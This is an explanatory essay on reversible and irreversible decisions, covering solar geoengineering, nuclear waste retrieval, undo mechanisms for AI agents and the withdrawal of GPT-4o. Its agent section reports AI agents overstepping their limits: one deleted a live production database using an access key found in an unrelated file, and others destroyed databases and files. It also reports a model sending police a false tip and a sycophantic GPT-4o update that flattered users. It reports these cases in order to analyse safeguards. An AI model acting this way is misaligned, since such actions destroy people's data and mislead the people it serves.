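Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli start-up founded in 2023, is developing its own reflective particle and systems to spread and monitor it. It has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that it would be irresponsible not to have the technology ready if governments decide they need it.

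Reports on Stardust's field tests conflict. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) said outdoor experiments could start as early as April. But in April, Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, reported that Yedvab had ruled out field tests until specific rules exist. Stardust had not yet said what its particle was made of, though Yedvab promised details within months.

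Infobae also reports that Stardust describes the cooling as fast and reversible. That fairly describes how the particles are meant to work, but the company could not promise that ending a large programme would be harmless. Stardust researchers Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) propose safety and controllability requirements for any such system, including their own, and invite discussion of them.

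Critics object to the secrecy as well as the risk. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, told The Atlantic that nobody knows what Stardust intends to put into the stratosphere for profit. IO+ reports that Douglas MacMartin, a Cornell University researcher who led the 2019 detection study, thinks the company is moving much too fast. IO+ also warns that a conflict or financial collapse could end a programme suddenly and cause termination shock.

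A proprietary particle would make some of Parker and Irvine's safeguards harder to apply, because they rely on several countries being able to take over within months. That would be difficult if one company controlled the recipe and the equipment. Governments could avoid this by requiring access to both, or by keeping a sulphate system in reserve. The estimate of how long sulphate stays in the stratosphere comes from volcanic eruptions. Eruptions don't release engineered particles, so Stardust would have to find out by experiment how quickly its own particle falls out.

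In December 2026, Kushnir, one of the company's researchers, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. Better tools could show where the particles go and how long they stay. They would do less to help scientists detect a change in rainfall sooner, because scientists already measure rainfall well and the long wait is due to natural variation in the weather.

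## Nuclear waste that can be retrieved for a limited time

People could retrieve nuclear waste from an underground store fairly easily for perhaps a century, but the barriers around it have to work for thousands of years, so they could fail long after retrieval had become difficult. A programme to cool the planet would pose a similar problem on a much shorter timescale, because it would be easiest to stop in its first years, before anyone could tell how it was affecting rainfall.

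The most dangerous waste is either spent reactor fuel or the residue left after reprocessing, which extracts reusable uranium and plutonium from that fuel. Bergen puts the timescale for managing it at 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on how a country makes and treats its fuel. In geological disposal, engineers seal the waste in containers and place them in tunnels several hundred metres down, in stable rock such as clay, granite or salt. They pack clay or other material around the containers and eventually fill the tunnels and shafts. Each layer slows the groundwater that could carry radioactive material back to the surface. The aim is passive safety, meaning the site stays safe even if nobody looks after it.

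### Reversing a decision and retrieving a container

In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), a working group from 15 countries defined reversibility as the ability to change or reverse decisions as a disposal project goes forward, and retrievability as the ability to recover the waste once it is in the repository. A government that abandons a site before any waste arrives has reversed a decision without retrieving anything. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which takes waste from the American weapons programme, staff have twice retrieved a package because of doubts about quality assurance, but the project carried on.

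Retrieving a container removes a source of future leaks, but it doesn't clean up anything that has already escaped. Retrieval also becomes harder at each stage of a repository's life.

| Where the container is | How people would get it out | What still needs human care |
|---|---|---|
| Surface store | Collect it, as the design intends | The whole store |
| Open disposal cell underground | Reverse the steps that put it there | Cells, tunnels and shafts |
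| Sealed cell | Prepare the access, then remove the seal | Tunnels and shafts |
| Behind filled tunnels | Dig out the tunnels again | Security and records |
| Closed repository | Dig new shafts and build new surface plants | Nothing for safety, though monitoring may continue |
| Distant future | Mine the waste, because containers may have decayed | Nothing |

Decisions also become harder to reverse because each one builds on earlier ones. A country can change its mind about a site cheaply when it has only drilled test holes there, but not after it has dug the tunnels and filled half of them.

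For practical purposes, the waste can be retrieved only until workers seal the last shaft. The Nuclear Energy Agency maintains that recovery would remain possible in principle even long after closure, because the waste stays in one place. It compares the effort to saving the ancient Egyptian temples of Abu Simbel. The people doing it would need a new licence, new plants to handle the waste and somewhere else to put it, and the work would probably cost at least as much as the original disposal.

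### A century of access and thousands of years of risk

People have given several reasons for keeping the waste retrievable. Later generations might want the uranium and plutonium as fuel, or find a way to make the waste less harmful. The repository might perform worse than expected, or public attitudes might change.

The French sociologist Yannick Barthe objected in 2010 that the time limit on retrieval undermines these reasons. As Bergen recounts the argument, new ways of using or treating the waste will probably take a long time to develop, and the repository may be closed by then. Predictions about the barriers also become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so people would lose the ability to respond to a failure when it was becoming more useful.

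The numbers support Barthe. If a barrier were equally likely to fail in any year of the next 10,000, the chance that it would fail in the first hundred would be only 1%. The chance would be even lower if containers perform as designers expect, since a Swiss safety study cited by the Nuclear Energy Agency predicts complete containment for 10,000 years or more. A century without a failure would also provide little reassurance. If the chance that a failure was already on its way started at 20% and the average delay were 10,000 years, Liski and Salanié's formula would lower that chance only to 19.8% after the first century.

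But a bad weld, a crack that the geologists missed or a flooded tunnel could cause trouble within years, and engineers who have never built such a store are likely to make mistakes of this kind. Retrievability is a sensible precaution against these failures. Scientists can also look for early signs of the slow failures, for example by comparing how fast test containers corrode with the predicted rate. Barthe's objection is strong against offering retrievability as protection for the distant future, but weaker against using it while people are still filling the tunnels and learning how they behave.

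### Could a country still choose something else?

Barthe's objection is about how long the waste stays retrievable. Bergen also asks whether a country could abandon burial as a policy if problems arose, and whether burial does everything possible to undo the waste's consequences.

Bergen answers the first question using American history from 1944 to 1987, starting when the Hanford site in Washington State got its first store for liquid military waste. In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reported that deep burial could be safe and feasible after more research. The committee expected that nobody would want the waste back. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was confident that the waste problem could be solved and saw little need to study alternatives systematically.

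In 1970 the commission proposed a site at Lyons, Kansas, but abandoned it two years later, partly because old oil and gas boreholes ran through it. It then proposed storing the waste on the surface, where it could be retrieved, but critics warned that the stores might become cheap permanent dumps. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and the government dropped the surface storage plan the following year. Officials also looked into sending waste into space or burying it under the seabed or polar ice.

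Meanwhile the reprocessing industry was failing, and in 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. The country now had to dispose of whole spent fuel, which meant more waste that stayed dangerous for longer. Under pressure to find an answer quickly, officials returned to burial, the option they knew best. In 1982 Congress passed a law intended to have repositories working by 1998, and in 1987 it limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration later abandoned that site, but burial remained the preferred solution.

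Bergen interprets this as lock-in. Research budgets, regulations, laws and the belief that safety means containment each made it slightly harder to change course, and together they made it very hard. The United States became committed to a technology without a working civilian site. In Bergen's view, promising that people could retrieve the waste did not weaken this commitment, because it made burial more acceptable and alternatives seem less urgent. The Nuclear Energy Agency nearly confirms this by describing retrievability provisions as a way to reduce the risk that a repository project will not go ahead.

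The same history also fits a simpler explanation, that officials kept choosing burial because it was the best option they had. Bergen admits that nobody can prove what they would have done if a better one had existed. The reply is that decades of commitment to burial helped keep alternatives undeveloped, and that judgements about which option is better rest on values that became dominant in the 1950s. This is plausible for research into treating the waste, but less convincing for space disposal, because a failed launch could scatter the waste, which would be bad under anyone's values. Most other countries with nuclear power have also settled on burial. Bergen suspects that some of them are locked in too, but their agreement could equally mean that burial is a good idea.

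On the second question, Bergen says that burial contains the waste but does not eliminate it. A process called partitioning and transmutation would separate out long-lived elements and convert them into shorter-lived ones. In theory, this could reduce the dangerous period to between 500 and 1,000 years. But by the time the process was available on a large scale, many repositories might be closed, and waste already fixed in glass or concrete would be hard to process.

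Bergen concludes that geological disposal is, in practice, an irreversible technology, and that the Nuclear Energy Agency's provisions don't satisfy the reasons given for them. This doesn't imply that burial is wrong. Transmutation would be expensive, would carry security risks and might create its own lock-in, and the remaining waste would still need containment. Bergen accepts that reversibility has to be weighed against safety, justice and cost.

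### Why closing the site may be the safeguard

Supporters of permanent burial can accept that it is practically irreversible and argue that this makes it safe. In most cases, halting an intervention helps because the intervention creates the hazard, but nuclear waste already exists. Halting disposal leaves it on the surface, where somebody has to guard it, maintain the buildings and renew the containers for as long as it remains dangerous, which is longer than any institution has ever lasted.

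Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that war, bankruptcy or political collapse ends this care. The chance of abandonment is then about 10% over a century, 26% over three centuries and 63% over a thousand years. A closed repository doesn't run this risk, because its safety doesn't depend on anyone's care. The Nuclear Energy Agency made a similar argument in 1995, that temporary storage passes responsibility to later societies, which might neglect it and whose stability nobody can guarantee. Barthe (2016) quotes and criticises this passage in *Technical democracy and nuclear waste*.

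Keeping a repository open so that people can retrieve the waste has some of the same drawbacks as surface storage. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists the continuing exposure of workers to radiation, the risk of accidents and the cost of keeping tunnels stable and dry. The site would also need guards and inspectors, because spent fuel contains plutonium and an open repository is easier for thieves to enter. The worst outcome might be that a society in turmoil leaves the repository open and never seals it properly.

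Retrieval can also do more harm than the fault it is meant to correct. If a container began to leak deep underground, digging it out might endanger the workers more than leaving it there would endanger anyone else. The agency therefore treats retrieval as a contingency to plan for in the hope that it won't be needed.

The weakness of this case is that passive safety depends on predictions about thousands of years, which nobody can check in advance. If those predictions are wrong, closure will have removed the easy remedy. Barthe calls irreversible disposal a "regime of promise", in which the public must trust the promise and later generations are left with "powerless regret" if it fails. Barthe contrasts it with a "regime of experimentation", in which people keep revisiting the decision and treat distrust as a democratic virtue.

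The Nuclear Energy Agency insists that regulators must judge a closed repository safe without counting on retrieval, and that the ability to retrieve waste doesn't justify going ahead without convincing evidence. If both sides accept this rule, they mainly disagree about when to close the repository. Keeping it open is worthwhile as long as people are still learning things about the rock and the containers that could change their minds, but after that it mostly prolongs the risk of neglect.

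### A hundred years, by French law

France is trying to keep its nuclear waste accessible for a period and then close the disposal site permanently. Before 1990 its planners intended irreversible disposal, according to Barthe, but conflicts near possible sites pushed the issue into national politics. In 1991 parliament ordered research into three approaches, and in December 1998 the government imposed the principle of reversibility.

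The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2016 defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Reversibility relies on gradual construction, adaptable design and flexible operation. The 2016 law requires it to last at least a hundred years.

Opponents challenged the time limit before France's Constitutional Council, arguing that the law did not guarantee reversibility beyond a century, according to a summary published by AHJUCAF (2023), an association of French-speaking supreme courts. The Council upheld the law in October 2023. A parliamentary commission on nuclear safety thought that reversibility seemed possible only in the first few decades of operation, according to an extract posted by the opponents' site Bure en Retz.

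The law will apply to Cigéo, a repository planned about 500 metres underground in clay near the village of Bure in eastern France. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) gives its capacity as 83,000 cubic metres of waste and its estimated cost as 33.36 billion euros, and reports that retrieving packages is not funded. Later generations would therefore have a legal right to retrieve the waste but would have to pay for it themselves.

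Andra, the national waste agency, applied for permission to create the repository in January 2023, and the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, gave its opinion in November 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository*, Andra must add to its safety case before the repository opens, and the repository may at first open only for a pilot phase.

A public inquiry followed from 18 May to 16 July 2026. La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* reports 3,166 contributions, with 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against. In September the inquiry commission supported the project with two reservations. One was that reviews of reversibility should go to parliament every five years, and the other concerned a limit of 6,000 packages in the pilot phase. The commission also recommended continuing research into long-term storage, which would partly address Bergen's worry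 about neglected alternatives. The next step is a government decree authorising the repository, which local officials and businesses expect in 2027.

The pilot phase is meant to end in a real decision, under a procedure described by Anccli (2026), the association of France's local nuclear information committees. Andra reports on the results, the regulator and a national review board comment, and a parliamentary office evaluates them. The government then presents a bill adapting the conditions of reversibility, and the regulator can authorise full operation only after that. A pilot with 6,000 packages can show whether machines can put containers in and take them out again, but not how those containers will hold up in 5,000 years.

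### What retrieval costs at Asse II

Germany is preparing to retrieve waste that its owners intended to leave underground. Between 1967 and 1978, the operators of Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, placed 125,787 drums and other containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there, officially as research. They stacked the early drums neatly, but later tipped many drums down slopes from loading vehicles and covered them with salt. Tipping was quicker and exposed workers to less radiation, but it made the drums much harder to recover.

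Salty water has been entering the mine since 1988, at about 12 cubic metres a day for most of that time. In 2010 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection compared filling the mine with concrete, moving the waste deeper and bringing it to the surface. It chose retrieval because it could not show that the waste would be safe in the long term if it stayed in the mine. A 2013 law made retrieval the official goal, unless it would put workers or the public at unacceptable risk.

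In its 2020 plan, the federal waste company BGE, which now runs the mine, aimed to start bringing waste up in 2033. It first has to dig a new shaft and build plants to treat and store the waste. BGE estimated that costs before retrieval begins would total about 3.35 billion euros, or roughly 27,000 euros per container. Retrieval would then take decades, and Germany would still need another repository for the waste.

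These figures can't be applied directly to a modern repository. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers the difficulties at Asse instructive, but not representative of what will happen at a future site for high-level waste. Nobody would now store waste in an old mine full of holes or tip drums down a slope. Robust containers in carefully mapped tunnels should be easier to recover, although high-level waste is far more radioactive.

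Asse gives some support to both sides of the argument about closure. The failure appeared ten years after the last drum went in, well within the century that French law allows, and people discovered it because they could still enter the mine. But the large chambers that miners had left empty also helped cause the failure. Over the decades, the surrounding rock pressed into them and cracked, which let the water in.

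## AI agents whose actions can be undone

If a company keeps its backups for only a month, it may have only that long to restore records that an AI agent has damaged. By comparison, French law requires the radioactive waste at Cigéo to stay retrievable for at least a hundred years.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Its output can include tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name a tool, such as "delete file", and give details, such as which file. An ordinary program carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then produces the next call. The tools may search files, run code, send emails or make payments. A long task can involve hundreds of calls, and a person approves each one only if the people who set up the agent require it.

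### Restoring, compensating, or neither

When an AI agent's action turns out to be a mistake, people can sometimes restore a saved state, for example by replacing an altered file with an earlier copy. If an exact reversal is impossible, a second action may compensate for the first, such as cancelling a wrong booking and paying the fee. But some actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or revealing a confidential document to a stranger.

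Compensation is an old idea in database engineering. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into short steps, each paired with a step that makes up for it. If a program has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and separates the agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state is the text it works from, including its instructions, notes and earlier results. People can always roll that back by deleting everything after a chosen point. They can roll back the world only in part, and how much depends on what the agent did.

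Rolling back an agent without undoing its effects can make things worse. If an agent is returned to its state before it sent an email, it has no record of the email and may send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

Zhai and colleagues prove that when a user changes a request halfway through a task, no method can fully satisfy the new request if the agent has already done something irreversible that conflicts with it. This follows directly from their definitions, so it isn't evidence of how common such actions are. It is useful in practice because it draws attention to the agent's tools. A better model can't unsend an email, but a mail program that holds messages for ten minutes gives people time to cancel one.

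They also tested a method that finds the earliest conflicting action and returns to the point just before it, keeping all earlier work. In 1,008 runs, the results were about as good as starting again, with roughly a fifteenth of the wasted steps. But the tools were simulated, and each was correctly labelled as having effects that could or could not be undone. The user also objected while the agent was still working, which is an easier problem than harm discovered later.

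### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, sort tool calls into five classes.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
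| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information or does damage that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act without explicit permission |

R1 has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A log of everything the agent did might meet only the first requirement.

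The classifier is an ordinary program that looks up the tool in a registry and checks the details of the call. The call's worst effect determines its class, and any call the program doesn't recognise counts as R4. A gate then applies the policy. In the version Waghmare and Sufi tested, the gate prompts a person before any call in R2, R3 or R4 and otherwise leaves the existing permissions in force. An owner can lower some calls to R1 by arranging a backup, but must declare how long it will last, and the system must confirm that the backup exists before the call goes ahead.

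The registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are labelled R4 and only 31 are labelled R1. Even 31 may be too many. Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, including all 31 R1 labels, and agreed with only one of those, moving the other 30 to more serious classes. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. But many of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and who might already have seen the change, which are easy to overlook when calling something restorable.

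### What went wrong when they tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether undoing worked. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

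They found similar problems with Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their files. The command for undoing the agent's change worked in simple cases, but if a colleague had since recorded another change, it removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with its starting state would have counted the recovery as a success.

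Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the program. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. All three browsers lost the text when it was in a more elaborate text editor.

These were small tests on made-up data, with two or four examples in most cases, so they can't measure how often recovery fails. They show that a saved copy is not enough once other people have built on the mistake. Simply restoring the copy will destroy more of their work the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

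### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to use an off switch.

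In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that such deletions were permanent. Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

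Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company's newest usable backup was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups, but does not say outright that the data came from one. PocketOS got its database back because Railway had a copy that PocketOS could not reach, but the recovery came too late for the people who had been waiting for cars. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

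The other case shows how a series of reasonable steps can end in a deletion. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes using the agent Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes online infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and then copied the missing file across to help.

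The agent loaded that file, which listed the live systems of Grigorev's online course platform, and ran the command to destroy everything on the list. It had explained that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually, and Grigorev had agreed with the reasoning. Two and a half years of student work disappeared, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, the hosting company, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

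Grigorev took most of the blame, and Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, restores one every day as a test, and personally runs any command that deletes things.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an AI agent that deleted about 48,000 working files and the stored history that could have restored them, with no recovery reported. The account rests on a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

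In all of these cases, people found out quickly, because a missing database is hard to overlook. Wrong information in an existing database can go unnoticed for much longer.

### An error found after 45 days

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and asks an agent to merge duplicate records. On day 0 the agent accidentally removes the allergy notes from 600 of them. The clinic makes a backup every night and keeps it for 30 days, so each edit is easy to undo at first. Every day the clinic prescribes medicine to 1% of its patients, including about six whose notes are missing.

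On day 20 a patient has an allergic reaction. The staff assume nobody asked about allergies. They find the real cause on day 45, after a few more cases.

| Day the staff find the error | Is there a clean backup? | Prescriptions already written from the wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 6 |
| 10 | Yes | 60 |
| 25 | Yes | 150 |
| 45 | No | 270 |

By day 45 the oldest backup is from day 15, and all 30 backups are exact copies of the damaged records. The last clean backup, made the night before the agent's work, expired about two weeks earlier. The agent finished its job on day 0, so switching it off or replacing its model with an earlier version would not restore the records.

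A clean copy survives only if the latency plus the detection lag is shorter than the time the clinic keeps its backups. Here the latency was 20 days and the detection lag was 25, a total of 45 days, but the clinic kept backups for only 30. A clean copy would still have existed if the staff had found the cause within nine days of the first reaction, but they would already have written about 170 prescriptions from the wrong records. Restoring the records can't undo an allergic reaction, and restoring a whole backup would also erase a month of correct entries.

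Keeping one backup a month for a year would have preserved the older allergy notes. A log of each edit and the value it replaced would be better, because staff could reverse the agent's edits and keep everyone else's. They would also need to know which prescriptions to check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems. If an agent acts on a record that later proves bad, the vast majority of the systems surveyed offer no way to work out which of its decisions need repair.

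Real mistakes by agents have gone unnoticed for more than 45 days. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the White House said Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September. Anthropic stopped the test process after finding the tip and informed the police in October. It judged that such incidents had caused minimal harm, but the police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

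### Why reversible steps can make an irreversible sequence

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning research, an action is reversible if some series of further actions restores the earlier state. In principle, a sequence of reversible actions is also reversible, because someone can undo the actions in reverse order. But this works in practice only if every means of undoing lasts until someone needs it and nobody else has built on the result in the meantime.

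Neither condition held at the clinic. Removing the notes was reversible as long as a clean backup existed, and deleting an old backup is normally harmless if the current records are correct. Each action was acceptable on its own, but together they destroyed the notes. A gate that checked the agent's edits one at a time would have found a valid backup for each and allowed them all. The label R1 was true on day 0 but false by day 45, although nobody had touched the records since.

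Calls can also combine to do harm that neither would do alone. Reading a private file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent that has read the file can put its contents in the web address it requests, which reveals them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add a rule for whole sessions. Once an agent has read any data, a call that could send data out counts as R4, unless it goes only to approved destinations.

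They applied the rule to recorded runs of an older Claude model. It would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the action that carried out the attacker's goal. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have paused 18. The improvement came entirely from treating web pages as a possible leak.

Over 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule triggered only nine more requests for approval than the simpler rule's 1,895. But both rules interrupt people often. Under the session rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. People who have to approve that many calls may stop reading them carefully.

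Other designs try to show the limits of undoing. *POLAR* has software search for a way to reverse a call before allowing it, and gives the call a score instead of a yes or no. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks which steps it can and can't restore, to avoid an "illusion of complete reversibility". Both would help with a mistake someone has just made. To help the clinic, the software would also have to track when each backup expires and who has used the records since.

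### Attempts to train caution into agents

Before language models became the usual basis for agents, researchers tried to train agents to avoid irreversible side effects. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a door, it may knock over a vase on the way. Nobody can list every object an agent shouldn't break, so the researchers looked for a general penalty for such side effects.

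In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability. The penalty for being in state *x* instead of a baseline state *b* is

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*))

where *R* measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from one state to another. In one version, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent loses *β* × *d* from its reward, where *β* sets how much side effects matter.

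Suppose a room has ten floor tiles and one vase, which is either whole or broken. That makes 20 possible states. If we ignore distances, walking to another tile incurs no penalty, because the agent can walk back. Breaking the vase puts the ten states with a whole vase out of reach, so *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. If the shortcut through the vase saves 1 point, the agent will go around the vase whenever *β* is more than 2.

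A delayed harm is harder to penalise than an immediate one. If the agent leaves a tap running, the floor is still dry at the next step. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The comparison works only if the agent can predict the flood.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a set of extra goals instead of a list of states. Its penalty is based on

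sum over the extra goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could expect to do at goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but this formula also penalises gains, so it discourages an agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need. The goals don't have to reflect what people care about. In a 2020 study, a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a game with complex, changing patterns.

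In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. High confidence, as with a whole vase and a broken one, suggests that the change is irreversible, while low confidence suggests that it is reversible. The researchers used these estimates to penalise or block risky actions. The method needs no human labels, but it would struggle with the clinic's records, because a record with a missing allergy note looks the same as the record of a patient without allergies.

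All three methods were tried mainly in games and other small simulated worlds, where an agent can practise the same situation thousands of times. A company's computer systems have far too many states to list, and an agent learning by trial and error could delete a real database. Recent work on language-model agents draws more on database engineering, and much of the protection has moved from the agent's training to the software around it. *POLAR* describes two systems, STRATUS and ToolEmu. STRATUS records the agent's actions and reverses them if they make a fault worse, while ToolEmu tries out tool calls in a simulated environment before anyone uses the agent.

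### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Training still matters when an agent finds a route that the surrounding software doesn't guard, as it did at PocketOS. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour Anthropic aims for when training its Claude models. They write that humanity must avoid irrecoverable mistakes in the transition to powerful AI, though it doesn't have to get everything right. Because training is imperfect, a model may have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct these before they spread. The constitution therefore gives the highest general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, which includes letting people with the proper authority stop an action.

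The constitution also says that in everyday work, Claude should consider how reversible a possible harm would be. On long tasks, Claude should avoid unnecessary delays, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse later. But it should take special care with destructive actions, because the moment before one is when asking a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Askell and colleagues add that refusing to help is never automatically safe, so Claude can't stop and ask about everything.

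The PocketOS deletion happened three months after Anthropic published this document, and Crane says the project's instructions also prohibited destructive commands. One failure can't show how well the guidance works, since nobody reports the deletions that an agent stopped to ask about. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their intentions. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that access keys and deletion commands need limits that an agent can't override.

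Both approaches work best when the danger is recognisable at the time. An agent about to delete a database can stop and ask, and a hosting company can delay the deletion by 48 hours. At the clinic, merging duplicate records looked like routine tidying, so the staff would probably have given permission if the agent had asked.

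## AI models withdrawn after release

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can keep earlier versions for as long as it likes. If an update goes wrong, the company can switch everyone back within a day or so, but it can't undo the update's effects on the people who used it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT in May 2024, illustrates both points. OpenAI withdrew one update to it within days, and later withdrew the whole model twice.

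### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, which reduced the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

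Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, and people seemed to like the update. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

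Asking more users whether they liked the update would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery. The training had the same weakness, since OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

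The harm showed early because users could see the flattery in a single conversation, and OpenAI's rollback quickly removed the cause. But if someone had quit their job on Saturday because the chatbot encouraged it, restoring the old version on Tuesday would not have got them the job back. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted on such advice.

### Removed, restored and retired

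OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Paying customers protested, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. In its retirement notice of 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which would be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users.

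Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 public posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Some people valued a relationship they had built over months of conversation, and others doubted that the newer models were an adequate replacement. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its output, and who felt that its removal had wiped out that effort. Both studies drew on the backlash, so they can't show how most users felt.

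Withdrawing a model therefore removed a fault in April, when users went back to the older version. The August withdrawal hurt people because it took away an older version they had organised part of their lives around.

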